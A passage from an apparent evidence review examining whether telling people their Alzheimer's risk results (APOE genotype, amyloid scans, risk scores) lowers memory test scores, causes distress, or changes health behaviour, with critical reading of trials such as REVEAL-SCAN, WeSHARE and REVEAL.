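The later report also splits the participants by race. Among Black participants with raised amyloid, those who knew scored 2.01 points lower at six weeks and 1.63 lower at six months, both significant differences. There was no significant effect among everyone else with raised amyloid. The interval for Black participants at six weeks runs from −3.57 to −0.45, twice as wide as the interval for all 84 people. If scores varied about as much in both, that width implies around 20 Black participants, or ten in each arm. Among the other 64 or so, those who knew would then have scored about half a point lower, so the lack of a significant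 effect doesn't mean there was none. Counting both visits, both amyloid groups and the split by race, the report contains twelve comparisons, of which three were significant. Ten people per arm are too few to establish the harm, but the finding deserves a larger trial, since an average could easily hide a harm concentrated in one group.

Both arms of REVEAL-SCAN already had a dementia risk estimate, so the trial measured only the extra effect of the amyloid result. If the risk estimate had lowered everyone's test scores by the same amount, the comparison would not have shown it.

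### A trial that returned a risk score

WeSHARE, a trial at Washington University in St. Louis, comes closer to testing a risk score. It offered cognitively unimpaired people aged 65 or over their APOE and amyloid results, along with an estimated risk of developing Alzheimer's symptoms within five years (Hartz, Jackson and colleagues, 2026, *No cognitive or psychological impact from returning research Alzheimer disease biomarkers*). The researchers randomly assigned those who accepted to receive all this either within several weeks or a year later, so the second group had no score from the study in the meantime.

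The researchers compared how much each arm changed at the volunteers' existing yearly assessments. Among people with raised amyloid, the cognitive composite changed less favourably in the informed arm, with a difference of −0.10 (95% interval −0.25 to 0.06). Among people without raised amyloid, the difference was −0.05 (−0.17 to 0.07). The two arms did not differ on clinicians' ratings of memory and everyday functioning, and any difference in symptoms of depression was well short of the size the researchers considered important.

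Hartz and colleagues used a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening they had decided in advance to treat as unimportant, of −0.26 for the composite. To show non-inferiority, the whole confidence interval must lie on the safe side of the margin, and for people with raised amyloid it does so by 0.01. A few different volunteers, or a bad day for two or three of them, could have pushed the interval past the margin. The result rules out a drop larger than a quarter of a point but allows any smaller one, so the title's claim of "no cognitive or psychological impact" is too strong.

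The number of people behind that interval is also uncertain. The preprint's abstract has two versions. One, *No evidence of cognitive or psychological impact*, reports that 147 people were randomised, 73 to early results and 74 to late ones, but that 187 received results. The other reports that 147 received them. Both give arm sizes of 70 and 66, a total of 136. The simplest explanation is that the team randomised 147 people, 11 dropped out before getting their results, and the figures of 187 and 147 for people who received results are both errors. If scores varied about equally among people with and without raised amyloid, the widths of the two intervals suggest that around 50 of the 136 had raised amyloid, fewer than in REVEAL-SCAN.

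People who expected to take the news badly could also stay away. In *Most people say they want to know their risk for Alzheimer's dementia* (Strait, 2025), 81% of the wider group of volunteers at the centre had said they would want their results if these became available. Of the 274 who were then actually offered them, 60% accepted. African American volunteers and those with an affected parent were more likely to refuse. The trial therefore had little chance of checking the large drop among Black participants in REVEAL-SCAN.

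WeSHARE's volunteers were also used to memory tests. They belonged to a long-running cohort that recruits people willing to take repeated cognitive examinations (Goswami, Hartz and colleagues, 2025, *Research Participant Interest in Learning Results of Biomarker Tests for Alzheimer Disease*). Someone who has taken such tests for years, and who chose to learn their risk score after reading a brochure about the pros and cons, is probably less easily unsettled than someone who finds a score in an app.

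### Why might knowing lower a test score?

Lineweaver and colleagues favour an explanation based on self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do a particular task. Someone who has come to expect a bad memory may give up on recalling the next detail of a story after a few seconds. In their data, people who rated their memory higher recalled somewhat more (a correlation of a little under 0.3), though this would also happen if people with good memories know that they have them.

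Karlawish and Green suggested another possibility, stereotype threat, which is the worry that one's performance will confirm a bad stereotype about one's group. Psychologists developed the idea to explain some of the differences in educational test results between sexes and between ethnic groups. The worry is thought to compete with the test for attention, which would hurt most in tasks that rely on working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. There is some sign of such worry after disclosure. Among 3,414 volunteers in *Amyloid Imaging and APOE Genotype Disclosure and Short-Term Psychological Distress*, those with riskier results had more intrusive thoughts.

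The word "stereotype" fits poorly here because the gene does raise the risk of dementia. In *APOE Genotype Knowledge and Its Impact on Cognitive Beliefs and Performance*, Barber, Menon and colleagues (2025) draw a comparison with diagnosis threat, in which people who have had a head injury do worse on a test if someone reminds them of the injury first. The effects in diagnosis threat research are usually small.

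If low self-efficacy is the cause, memory scores should stay low for as long as the person doubts their memory, whatever happens on the day of the test. Stereotype threat depends on a reminder, so its effect should be greatest just after one and then wear off.

### A reminder just before the test

Barber and colleagues tried to provoke the threat by telling all participants, at the start of each memory test, that its purpose was to find out how APOE genotype affects performance. Their online study included 195 cognitively unimpaired people aged 63 to 79, of whom 94 were ε4 carriers who knew it, 41 were carriers who did not, and 60 were non-carriers. Nine in ten of the people who knew their genotype had learned it at least three years earlier.

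Participants repeated some strings of digits forwards and others backwards, and tried to recognise faces, places and the pairings between them. None of these tests showed a significant difference between people who knew their genotype and people who did not. On backward digit span, the most demanding digit test because people have to reverse the string in their heads, carriers who knew their genotype got an average of 9.61 strings right, compared with 9.63 for carriers who did not know.

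The researchers had randomly assigned people to take either the digit tests or the recognition tests first, and the carriers' results differed by test order. Among carriers who began with the digits, those who knew their genotype got 8.7 backward strings right and those who did not got 11.0. Among carriers who did the digits last, those who knew got 10.4 right and those who did not got 7.6. Non-carriers showed no such pattern. Barber and colleagues suggest that the reminder unsettled the carriers who knew, that the feeling wore off during the session, and that some of them may then have tried harder to prove the expectation wrong.

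The explanation fits the carriers who knew, whose scores were 1.7 higher at the end than at the beginning, but it doesn't account for most of the reversal. Carriers who did not know scored 3.4 lower at the end, a change twice as large. They had no bad result to feel threatened by, so tiredness or luck is a better guess. There were only 41 of them, split between two orders, so each group had about 20.

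Barber and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and did not preregister it. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the data. Menon, Shoemaker and colleagues (2025) reported 196 participants and a p-value of 0.052 for the dip among carriers who did the digits first in the conference abstract of the same study, *Task Order Moderates the Effects of APOE Genotype Awareness*. The full paper has 195 participants and a p-value of 0.028.

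Barber and colleagues' questionnaire results are evidence against self-efficacy as the whole explanation. Carriers who knew their genotype were less confident than other carriers that effort could improve their memory (4.17 against 4.41 on a six-point scale) and that they could control their attention (3.85 against 4.20). Yet years after learning their result, they did as well on the tests overall. Their doubts may also have preceded the result, since people who feel they have little control over their memory might be more likely to want to know their genotype.

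### A worse score and a faster disease

Commenting on Lineweaver and colleagues' results, Karlawish and Green asked, "did disclosure of APOE worsen their disease?" They put it so starkly because, before symptoms appear, doctors and researchers judge the severity of Alzheimer's disease partly by how well people do on tests. By that measure, anything that lowers a score makes the disease worse.

Amyloid builds up over years, and the scan had found the plaques before anyone heard the result. A drop within six weeks of disclosure is therefore much more likely to come from distraction, worry or lower effort than from a change in the plaques. If disclosure sped up the disease, the gap between informed and uninformed people should widen from one visit to the next and eventually affect daily life. In REVEAL-SCAN, the gap did not widen between six weeks and six months. In WeSHARE, clinicians' ratings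 of memory and everyday functioning did not differ between arms (difference 0.0, −0.1 to 0.1; margin 0.5).

The disease develops over decades, so neither trial, at one year, rules out a slow effect. Barber and colleagues suggest that one could arise through a weaker sense of control, which other research links to worse memory later on, perhaps because people who think effort is pointless stop trying. Such an effect would take years of changed behaviour to appear, and none of these four studies lasted long enough to show it.

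A lower memory test score can be a nocebo-like harm even if the disease has not changed. If worry about amyloid makes someone lose track of a story in the clinic, it may also make them lose track of conversations at home. People who learn they carry the gene may notice and remember lapses they would once have ignored, a labelling effect like the one in the sham depression tests.

### Does a short-lived effect fit all four studies?

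REVEAL-SCAN's composite is a sum of four tests, so dividing its results by four gives the average drop per test. If WeSHARE's composite is an average of its tests, as such composites often are, its figures are already on that scale. The comparison is rough because the two trials didn't use identical sets of tests.

| Trial, people with raised amyloid | When tested | Average difference per test, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
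|---|---|---|---|
| REVEAL-SCAN | 6 weeks after disclosure | −0.22 | −0.41 to −0.03 |
| REVEAL-SCAN | 6 months after disclosure | −0.13 | −0.32 to 0.07 |
| WeSHARE | Yearly assessment | −0.10 | −0.25 to 0.06 |

These numbers look like a dip that shrinks with time. They are also consistent with a small, permanent drop of a little over a tenth of a standard deviation, which lies inside all three intervals. Zero effect lies inside two of the intervals and just outside the third. Hartz and colleagues found no evidence that it mattered how soon after disclosure the next yearly test came. This is slight evidence against a dip that fades, although a trial of this size could easily miss one.

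Barber and colleagues reported a different kind of short-lived effect, which fades within an hour but can return years after disclosure whenever someone mentions the gene. Both effects could have the same explanation, that people score lower while the result is on their mind, as it is for some weeks after the news and again after a reminder. If so, WeSHARE's volunteers, whose yearly visits were a familiar routine, would be the least likely to show a drop.

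Lineweaver and colleagues' study does not fit this pattern. Its carriers took the story test an average of eight months after disclosure, when a temporary dip should have mostly passed, but the gap was about five times as large as the biggest average in the table. People tested a month after hearing their result also did no worse than people tested much later, though the group was too small for the researchers to be sure. Story recall may be unusually vulnerable. REVEAL-SCAN's composite includes a delayed story, and a drop of one standard deviation on that test alone would come close to the whole 0.89 points. But the simpler explanation is that most of the gap came from how the groups were put together, which could have happened under Lineweaver and colleagues' design but not under the two trials' designs.

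The best guess is that people who learn their amyloid is raised do slightly worse on memory tests in the first weeks, by perhaps a fifth of a standard deviation, and that this effect shrinks or disappears within a year. The evidence for the early drop is one comparison of 41 people with 43 (p = 0.023), and a larger trial could still find no drop.

### Why a passing dip would still matter

A drop of a fifth of a standard deviation is too small for most people to notice, but it matters because doctors use cutoffs. If a clinic looks more closely at anyone who scores at least 1.5 standard deviations below average on a memory test, and scores follow a bell curve, about 67 of every 1,000 healthy people will fall below that line by chance. If all 1,000 had just had bad news that lowered their scores by 0.22 standard deviations, the number would be about 100. The extra 33 would have both a low score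 and a worrying biomarker, the combination that makes a doctor suspect early Alzheimer's disease. Lineweaver and colleagues warned of such false diagnoses, and with a gap as large as the one they found, about a third of healthy people would fall below the line.

A clinic could avoid most of this by testing memory before disclosing the risk result, or by retesting some months later before drawing any conclusion. Doctors already have reason to repeat a memory test when the result surprises them, but a result is less likely to surprise them if a scan has led them to expect it.

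Drug trials depend on even smaller differences. In a trial of solanezumab, a drug aimed at amyloid, people with raised amyloid but no cognitive impairment took the same type of composite cognitive test as in REVEAL-SCAN. NeurologyLive reported that after 240 weeks, scores had fallen by 1.43 points on the drug and 1.13 on placebo, a nonsignificant difference of 0.30. The six-week dip in REVEAL-SCAN was 0.89 points, nearly three times that difference and not far from the placebo group's total decline over more than four and a half years.

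If everyone in a trial knows that their amyloid is raised, the drop in memory scores should affect the drug and placebo groups alike and cancel out. Lineweaver and colleagues were concerned about trials in which only some people know their status, since an uneven split between the groups would look like an effect of the drug. The same problem arises when researchers compare volunteers who know their amyloid result with people in an ordinary study of ageing who were never told theirs, because knowing may explain part of the difference in scores.

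The timing of the first measurements can mislead researchers even when the groups are balanced. If they are taken a few weeks after disclosure, while scores are temporarily low, people will seem to improve as their scores recover. That recovery would hide some of the real decline in both groups, leaving less measured decline for the drug to slow.

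## Does learning of a risk cause lasting distress?

Worry may be one reason people do slightly worse on memory tests in the weeks after learning that their amyloid is raised. Distress would also be a harm even if memory stayed the same. Concern about distress was a major reason expert groups in the 1990s advised against testing healthy people for APOE ε4, and the first trial of disclosure set out to measure it.

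### The first REVEAL trial

Between 2000 and 2003, Green, Roberts and colleagues studied 162 healthy adults in Boston, Cleveland and New York who each had a parent with Alzheimer's (*Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease*, 2009). They randomly assigned 111 to learn their genotype and 51 not to. Everyone saw a chart of how Alzheimer's risk rises with age, in general and for people with an affected parent or sibling. Those told their genotype also saw a line for it on the chart and received a figure for their risk up to age 85. Of the 111, 53 learned that they carried ε4.

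Over the following year, the two groups had almost the same scores. On an anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 63, people who learned their genotype averaged 4.5 and those who did not averaged 4.4. On a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 60, the averages were 8.8 and 8.7. Doctors start to worry at about 16 on either scale. Green and colleagues could rule out a difference of five points, the size they considered meaningful.

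Average depression scores rose in both groups, from about 6 before the trial to almost 9 afterwards. Learning the genotype can't explain a rise that also occurred in people who did not learn it. But everyone had seen the extra risk that comes with an affected parent, and comparing the groups would not detect any low mood this caused in both. People may also play down low mood when they hope to qualify for a study, which could have made the scores before the trial too low.

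The third questionnaire was the Impact of Events Scale, which asks about one event, in this case the risk assessment. It has 15 items, such as "I thought about it when I didn't mean to". Answers score 0 for "not at all", 1 for "rarely", 3 for "sometimes" and 5 for "often", so the total runs from 0 to 75. A total of 20 or more may indicate significant distress.

| Average score on the Impact of Events Scale | 6 weeks | 6 months | 12 months |
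|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers who learned their genotype | 9.4 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| Non-carriers who learned their genotype | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| People who did not learn their genotype | 6.7 | 8.9 | 7.7 |

Carriers were more distressed than non-carriers over the year (p = 0.01), but much of the difference came from relief among non-carriers. Carriers scored an average of 1.4 points higher than people who did not learn their genotype, with a 95% interval from 1.7 points lower to 4.4 points higher.

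The carriers' distress scores barely fell, although Green and colleagues called their distress transient. The gap between the carriers and the uninformed group closed mainly because the uninformed group's score rose. With only about 50 people in each group, all of these changes could be due to chance.

The uninformed group was also unusual because its members had come for a result and not received it. Some were unhappy about that, and 16% left the trial, compared with 5% of those who learned their genotype. The group is the right comparison for a volunteer who wants the test. But someone who had never heard of the test would have no thoughts about it, so all the distress reflected in a score of 8.5 a year after the news would be new.

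### The first three days

Many more people have since answered the same questionnaire while applying to join AHEAD, a pair of trials of lecanemab, an antibody that targets amyloid, in people without symptoms. All the applicants had a brain scan. *Amyloid Imaging and APOE Genotype Disclosure* covers the 3,414 who also chose to learn their APOE genotype at the same visit. Staff phoned them 24 to 72 hours later, and about 3,100 completed the scale. *Amyloid Imaging and APOE Genotype Disclosure and Short-Term Psychological Distress* gives these averages:

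| Amyloid on the scan | No copy of ε4 | One copy | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not detected | 5.5 | 7.6 | 9.1 |
| Intermediate | 4.9 | 9.3 | 13.9 |
| Raised | 8.7 | 10.4 | 14.1 |

Both kinds of bad news were associated with higher scores. People with two copies of the gene and a clear scan scored about the same as people with raised amyloid and no copy. The highest average was 14.1, slightly below the score for answering "sometimes" to five of the 15 questions and "not at all" to the rest. Younger people, women, people with an affected relative and people who already had doubts about their memory also tended to score higher.

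A single phone call within three days can't show whether distress lasts, and it may miss some distress because intrusive thoughts have had little time to accumulate. The study had no comparison group of people who received no results. Its questions referred only to the scan, so people may have underreported distress about the gene. People with raised amyloid had also just learned that they qualified for a drug trial, which may have softened the news. People who get a risk score from an app don't have the prospect of a trial.

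### Months and years later

Golan Shekhtman, Schnaider Beeri and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional response to amyloid beta status disclosure among research participants*, followed 199 cognitively unimpaired Israelis for about six months after an amyloid scan. Of the 21 with raised amyloid, most reported no more depression than before the scan, and their anxiety fell by an average of 0.62 points on a five-point scale. But the first reading came on the day of the scan, when people were anxious about what it might show, and anxiety often falls once the waiting ends. The 21 also had a median age of 81, and the researchers told older people that amyloid predicts decline less well at their age, which may have made the result less distressing.

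Participants' motivation to change their lifestyle also fell, by 0.81 points in people with raised amyloid (p = 0.048) and 1.56 points in the others. Golan Shekhtman and colleagues suspect false reassurance. Part of the drop may come from the scale, because 15 of the 21 had given the highest possible answer before the scan, so their scores could not rise. The study also had no comparison group, and 83 other people who had the scan did not complete the second questionnaire.

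In *Long-Term Recall of Amyloid PET Results*, Scanlan, Heigert and colleagues (2025) questioned 92 people in Kansas six to nine years after a scan. Two-thirds remembered their result correctly, 28 could not remember it, and only three recalled the opposite result. People with raised amyloid forgot about as often as people without it. The result probably did not dominate the lives of those who forgot it, although a few may have forgotten because their memory was failing.

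Of the 23 people with raised amyloid who described their feelings about the scan, seven were positive, 11 neutral and five negative. The negative share was 22%, but with so few people the true share could be from about 7% to 44%. Nineteen of 23 said they would have the scan again.

Interviews give a better idea of how the feelings change. *Long-term impact of disclosing amyloid PET results to individuals* (van der Schaar, van der Flier and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 patients of an Amsterdam memory clinic, held about three years after their scans. All had gone to the clinic worried about their memory, although their test scores were normal. Most of the ten with raised amyloid described shock and dread at first, then less fear as the years passed without a rapid decline. One said the fear "fades, or at least becomes less". Nobody regretted learning the result.

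Yet 14 of the 17 brought up assisted dying or suicide without being asked, as something they might consider if they developed advanced dementia. At least four of these 14 had a clear scan, so a bad result alone doesn't explain these thoughts. Many had watched a relative decline, and Dutch law permits euthanasia under strict conditions, so the subject may come up more easily in the Netherlands. A mood questionnaire would miss such thoughts, and it is unclear whether they are a harm or sensible planning.

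People who already have symptoms fare worse. *A randomized controlled trial of amyloid positron emission tomography results disclosure* (Lingler, Sereika and colleagues, 2020) followed 82 people with mild cognitive impairment, each with a caregiver, for a year. Patients who learned they had raised amyloid showed moderate, lasting distress, as did their caregivers to a lesser extent. Depressive symptoms did not increase. Healthy people can reassure themselves that nothing has happened yet, but these patients already had memory problems that the scan now appeared to explain. Patients without raised amyloid became less sure what their condition meant.

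Lingler and colleagues' result matches a pattern in milder cases, where people are distressed about the result itself but are not more anxious or depressed in general. In *Analysis of Psychological Symptoms Following Disclosure of Amyloid–Positron Emission Tomography Imaging Results*, a 2023 study of people with memory complaints, the median score for distress about the result, on a revised version of the Impact of Events Scale, was 10 out of 88 for people with raised amyloid and 0 for those without. Changes in anxiety and depression did not differ significantly between the two groups. *Disclosure of Amyloid Status for Risk of Alzheimer Disease*, a Japanese study by Wake, Tabuchi and colleagues (2020), found no change in distress about the result, anxiety or depression over a year, but only ten of its 42 participants had raised amyloid.

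The general questionnaires probably miss some people who think about dementia most evenings but still sleep, work and enjoy meals. For others, the questionnaires probably measure what matters, and the event scale reflects only that these people have taken in serious news.

### What an average can hide

In Green and colleagues' trial, people who learned their genotype scored 0.7 points lower on the Impact of Events Scale than people who did not. That average combines carriers, who scored 1.4 points higher, with non-carriers, who scored 2.5 points lower. A company that reported only the average could truthfully say its test reduced distress, even though the reduction occurred only among people with good results.

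Averages within a group can mislead in the same way. In the AHEAD group that averaged 14.1, scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12.4. With that average and spread, between a quarter and a third of the group would score above 20, the level that may indicate significant distress. That would be at least 40 of the 170 people with two copies of the gene and raised amyloid. The same estimate for people with neither is about one in twenty or fewer.

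Green and colleagues' safety checks may show a similar concentration. Their counsellors reviewed 13 people whose mood scores had passed a warning level: three of the 51 who did not learn their genotype, four of the 58 non-carriers and six of the 53 carriers. Two of those six carriers had two copies of ε4, out of only three people in the trial who were told they had two copies. All 13 blamed other events, such as illness in the family or trouble at work, and three people are too few to support any conclusion about those with the worst result.

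The later trial CONNECT4 was much better placed to study people with two copies of APOE4. In *CONNECT4 APOE*, Wood, Langbaum and colleagues (2026) told 598 people aged 60 to 75 their genotype by phone or video, and 130 of them had two copies. Depression scores started at 0.8 on a 15-point scale and rose by less than half a point over six months. Distress about the result averaged 6.4 out of 60 in the first week and then fell by about a point.

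The same questionnaire also measured positive feelings, such as relief, which had faded by six months, so the combined score got worse even though distress had eased. These averages cover all three genotype groups. Everybody learned their result, so CONNECT4 can't show what would have happened to the same people if they hadn't.

None of these trials was large enough to reliably detect rare but severe reactions. If disclosure caused a breakdown in 1 in 100 carriers, a trial with 53 carriers would more likely than not have no cases.

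### Suicide and breakdown after Huntington's testing

Testing for Huntington's disease gives some idea of how often the worst outcomes happen. Huntington's is an incurable inherited brain disease, and each child of an affected parent has an even chance of inheriting the gene change that causes it. A positive test is much closer to a diagnosis than an Alzheimer's risk score is. *A Worldwide Assessment of the Frequency of Suicide* (1999) used questionnaires sent to testing centres around the world to gather reports on 4,527 people who had taken the test. Afterwards, five of them killed themselves and another 39 attempted suicide or entered a psychiatric hospital, 44 people in all (0.97%).

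All five who died already had signs of Huntington's disease, which itself greatly increases the risk of suicide. *Risk of mortality from suicide in patients with Huntington's disease is increased* (Alothman, Marshall and colleagues, 2022) used English health records from 2001 to 2019 and found that the odds of death by suicide were about nine times higher in people with Huntington's than in people without it. The survey had no comparison group of untested people at risk, so it can't show how many of the 44 events would have happened without testing.

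The timing is better evidence that the news played a part. Thirteen people without symptoms had one of these crises in the first year, and 11 of them had received bad news. If bad and good results were about equally common, one would expect six or seven by chance. The risk was higher in people with a psychiatric history in the previous five years and in people without a job. There may have been more than 44 crises, because a testing centre would not always hear about a crisis in someone it no longer saw.

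For Alzheimer's, the evidence so far is reassuring. In the solanezumab trial, volunteers who learned they had raised amyloid had no increase in depression, anxiety or suicidal thoughts, according to the summary in *Protocol for a double-blind placebo-controlled randomised controlled trial*. But a harm that affected one person in 1,000 would be very hard to detect in most studies of this kind, and it would affect 1,000 people if a phone company sent a frightening score to a million users.

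### False alarms and alerts that keep coming

Some people are frightened by a risk result even though they don't have the disease. A memory-prevention clinic in Monza, Italy, gives people their result on the blood marker p-tau217 together with an estimate of their dementia risk. In a separate group of people with memory complaints, only 64% of those above the clinic's cutoff had raised amyloid (Pozzi, Solivani and colleagues, 2026, *Dementia risk factors and biomarkers in subjective cognitive decline*). If that figure holds in Monza, 36 of every 100 people told that their marker is high do not have raised amyloid, and they will not find out unless they have a scan or a spinal-fluid test.

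Pozzi and colleagues found no difference in anxiety or depression between people above and below the cutoff, which is encouraging because the study took place in an ordinary clinic rather than a drug trial. However, the patients filled in the questionnaires only a week after learning their results, and most had gone to the clinic because they were worried about their memory.

A heart-rhythm alert on a watch warns of something that may be happening now, and a doctor can often check it with a heart tracing, so a false alarm can end within days. But the watch can send another alert the next week. The wearer may start taking their pulse, or sleep badly after a warning at bedtime.

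Studies of a single planned disclosure provide little evidence about whether risk scores on a watch cause lasting distress. Participants in AHEAD had one appointment, a trained person to ask and a follow-up call, whereas a watch can remind its wearer of the risk at any time. Anxious wearers probably fare worst. In Green and colleagues' trial, anxiety before disclosure strongly predicted anxiety afterwards, whatever people had learned. Anxious people also have more reason to keep checking the watch.

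### Who agreed to hear their result

Almost all the reassuring studies excluded people with serious mood problems. Green and colleagues excluded anyone above a set score for anxiety or depression, and Wood and colleagues screened their volunteers similarly. Makri, Angelidou and colleagues (2025) excluded people with severe anxiety or depression from their Greek trial, *Tele‐Genetic Versus Onsite Counseling for APOE Disclosure*, and still found more distress in ε4 carriers than in non-carriers over six months. *Informing Alzheimer’s Biomarker Communication* describes a study that excluded anyone who had ever attempted suicide or had thought about it in the past month. These rules protect volunteers, but they exclude the kind of people who were at greatest risk in the Huntington's survey.

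Many more people drop out of these studies by choice than are excluded by screening. Of the 301 people Green and colleagues interviewed by phone, 162 were randomised. Screening excluded nine of the rest, two of them for depression, and the remaining 130 chose not to continue, most of them before giving blood. Those who stayed were mostly white and had on average nearly 17 years of education. Wood and colleagues' volunteers were very similar: 93% were white, and four out of five had a relative with Alzheimer's.

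The volunteers also had a lot of help. Before giving blood, Green and colleagues' participants attended a 90-minute group session about the limits of the test. In Wood and colleagues' trial, nine in ten watched an educational video, and the conversation with a genetic counsellor took an hour on average. Phone and video calls worked about equally well, so a counsellor need not be in the room, but neither trial tested disclosure without a counsellor.

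Many volunteers had also expected worse news. Before learning their results, participants in Wood and colleagues' study estimated their chance of developing Alzheimer's at about 47% on average. Within a week of disclosure, that average had dropped by about 15 percentage points, even though 73% of them had just learned that they carried ε4. Makri and colleagues put the risk by age 85 at 25 to 40% with one copy of ε4 and 40 to 55% with two, so many carriers heard a figure no worse than they had feared.

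*Dementia risk communication. A user manual for Brain Health Services* warns that results from highly motivated research volunteers may not apply to the general population. One reason they might not is that people differ in how much they fear dementia beforehand. Most of the volunteers had believed their risk was above 30%, but a person who has never worried about dementia would be shocked if a health app told them, unprompted, that their risk was 30%.

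### People who say yes and then decline

The best evidence about people who choose not to learn their risk comes from WeSHARE's volunteers in St. Louis. In theory, 81% wanted their results, but only 60% of the 274 who were offered them accepted. If those 274 were as interested as the wider group, about 222 had wanted their results beforehand, and at least 58 of those, about one in four, changed their minds.

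In *Research Participant Interest in Learning Results of Biomarker Tests for Alzheimer Disease*, Black volunteers were 1.89 times as likely as white volunteers to decline their results, and people with an affected parent were 1.49 times as likely as people without one. Yet having an affected parent was also the main motive for many of the Amsterdam patients who chose to know. In AHEAD, it was associated with slightly more distress after disclosure, so people with an affected parent who declined may have judged their own reaction quite well.

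People who declined to learn their risk told the researchers that knowing would burden them or their families, that their memory felt fine, that they had already prepared, or that the predictions were too uncertain. According to Strait, many said an effective new treatment might change their minds. People might therefore be less likely to refuse a heart-disease score, which they can act on.

Studies of distress can only follow people who agree to learn their result, so they could underestimate the distress caused by giving results to everyone. Suppose 5% of people who agree have lasting distress, and 20% of those who decline would have had it. A study of those who agree would find a rate of 5%. If 40% of people would decline but everyone were given their result anyway, the rate would be 11%. Nobody knows the real rate for people who decline, because measuring it would mean telling them against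 their wishes.

An AI system that sends out unrequested scores reaches both groups without the screening, education or conversation that came with the reassuring results. Asking for general consent to "health insights" during watch setup doesn't solve this, because the question is hypothetical at that point, like the one to which 81% of the St. Louis volunteers said yes. If watch owners behaved like those volunteers, about one in four who agreed during setup would refuse a dementia score if asked again just before seeing it.

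## Do people act on a risk score, and does that help or hurt them?

A risk score can change how people behave even if it doesn't upset them. Many people expect the change to be for the better, because someone who learns that their own risk of a heart attack is high should find it easier to stop smoking than someone who has only read the general advice. Others expect a high score to make people fatalistic and a low one to make them complacent.

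Genetic results could plausibly motivate people to change their habits or discourage them from trying. A result from someone's own DNA feels personal, so it may get more attention than a leaflet, but people also tend to see genetic diseases as harder to control. The results may also have very little effect, because beliefs about risk only weakly influence habits.

### Eighteen trials of genetic results

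*The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* (Hollands, French and colleagues, 2016) combined 18 trials. Each compared adults who received a personal genetic estimate of disease risk with adults who received either no estimate or one based on other facts, such as family history. The diseases included lung cancer, type 2 diabetes, heart disease and melanoma, and in every case people could lower their risk by changing their behaviour. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 or a difference above zero means people who received the genetic estimate behaved more healthily.

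| Behaviour | Trials | People | Effect of the genetic result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting smoking | 6 | 2,663 | Odds ratio 0.92 | 0.63 to 1.35 |
| Healthier diet | 7 | 1,784 | 0.12 standard deviations | 0.00 to 0.24 |
| Physical activity | 6 | 1,704 | −0.03 standard deviations | −0.13 to 0.08 |
| Attending screening or a support programme | 2 | 891 | −0.04 standard deviations | −0.20 to 0.11 |
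| Drinking less alcohol | 3 | 239 | 0.07 standard deviations | −0.20 to 0.35 |
| Taking medication to lower the risk | 1 | 162 | Odds ratio 1.26 | 0.58 to 2.72 |
| Protecting skin from the sun | 1 | 73 | 0.43 standard deviations | −0.03 to 0.90 |

The physical activity result is fairly solid because the interval includes only tiny effects. The smoking result is much less certain. Of the smokers who received a genetic result, 9.3% quit, compared with 9.7% of the others, but given the interval, the quit rate among informed smokers could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 13%.

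One of the six smoking trials, from the United States, also pulls the average up. In it, 11% of the informed smokers quit against 5% of the others, but the informed smokers had also received four sessions of telephone counselling. In each of the other five trials, the informed smokers had lower odds of quitting. The combined odds ratio for those five, weighted by precision, is about 0.78, with an interval of roughly 0.58 to 1.04. Chance could explain that, and leaving out a trial after seeing its result can bias the estimate, but these five trials lean slightly towards harm.

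If there is a harm, complacency seems to explain it better than fatalism, though the evidence is too thin to settle the question. Among smokers who were told their genetic results, those with the high-risk variant were somewhat more likely to quit than those without it (odds ratio 1.26, interval 0.81 to 1.97). Fatalism would push that ratio below 1. Smokers who learn that they lack the variant may feel safer continuing to smoke.

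Only one of the six comparisons between bad and good genetic results was significant. It came from the first REVEAL trial, where ε4 carriers had 2.6 times the odds of non-carriers of reporting that they had changed their medication or vitamins. No vitamin is known to prevent Alzheimer's disease, so these people acted on their result with little prospect of benefit.

Hollands and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate quality for attendance and low quality for every other behaviour. Only four of the 18 trials had a low risk of bias, and most relied on self-reports even where an objective measure existed, such as a chemical test for smoking. In ten trials, the comparison groups differed from the informed groups in more than whether they received the genetic result.

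In online responses published by the BMJ (2016), several geneticists and psychologists objected to the review's conclusions. Janssens pointed out that 11 of the 18 trials had tested a single genetic variant, which changes a person's risk very little, and argued that nobody should have expected such a weak result to change behaviour. Hay and McBride suspected that the volunteers were already motivated, which left little room for improvement. The reviewers replied that this was unlikely across such varied groups.

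Janssens's objection is the better one, and it implies that stronger scores will have larger effects. But effects are also weak for other kinds of risk information. In *Can communicating personalized disease risk promote healthy behaviour change?*, French, Cameron and colleagues (2016) examined nine systematic reviews that covered blood tests, scans and risk calculators as well as genetic risk, and found that personal risk information by itself did little to change behaviour.

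### Stronger scores, delivered by a website

A polygenic risk score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants, sometimes millions, which answers part of Janssens's complaint. *The impact of supplementing traditional risk information with polygenic risk score* (Halmesvaara, Lonna and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 3,177 people from a Finnish national health survey to one of two ten-year risk estimates for type 2 diabetes and coronary heart disease. One estimate used ordinary facts such as weight, cholesterol and smoking, and the other added a polygenic score. Everyone received their estimate through a website, with a graph, a short health report and a calculator that showed how changing their habits would alter the number.

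About eleven weeks later, the two groups were almost identical. Both had a median of 1,560 effort-weighted minutes of exercise a week. Average alcohol intake was 2.9 drinks a week with the polygenic score and 2.7 without it, and both groups averaged 3.5 on a five-point scale for fruit and vegetables. Nineteen of 216 people with the polygenic score had sought medical care because of their results, as had 17 of 205 without it.

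Of these trials, this one is the closest to a score in an app, but both groups got a risk estimate, so the comparison tests only what the genetic part added. Only 1,200 of the 3,177 participants returned the survey on habits, and 471 returned the one on medical care. People at high risk of heart disease, who had the most reason to act, made up 22% of those randomised but 15% of those who returned the habits survey.

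Massachusetts General Hospital's PROACT 3 trial is directly testing whether people become complacent when they learn that their polygenic score for heart disease is not high. Adults with such scores get their result either immediately or a year later, according to Veeva's copy of the registry entry, *Impact of disclosing coronary artery disease polygenic risk score on cardiovascular health*. The researchers will compare the two groups' cardiovascular health after a year, using a standard American Heart Association index. They first planned to enroll 400 people, and by March 2026 Decentrialz's copy of the entry listed 500 and showed the trial as still recruiting.

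### After an amyloid result

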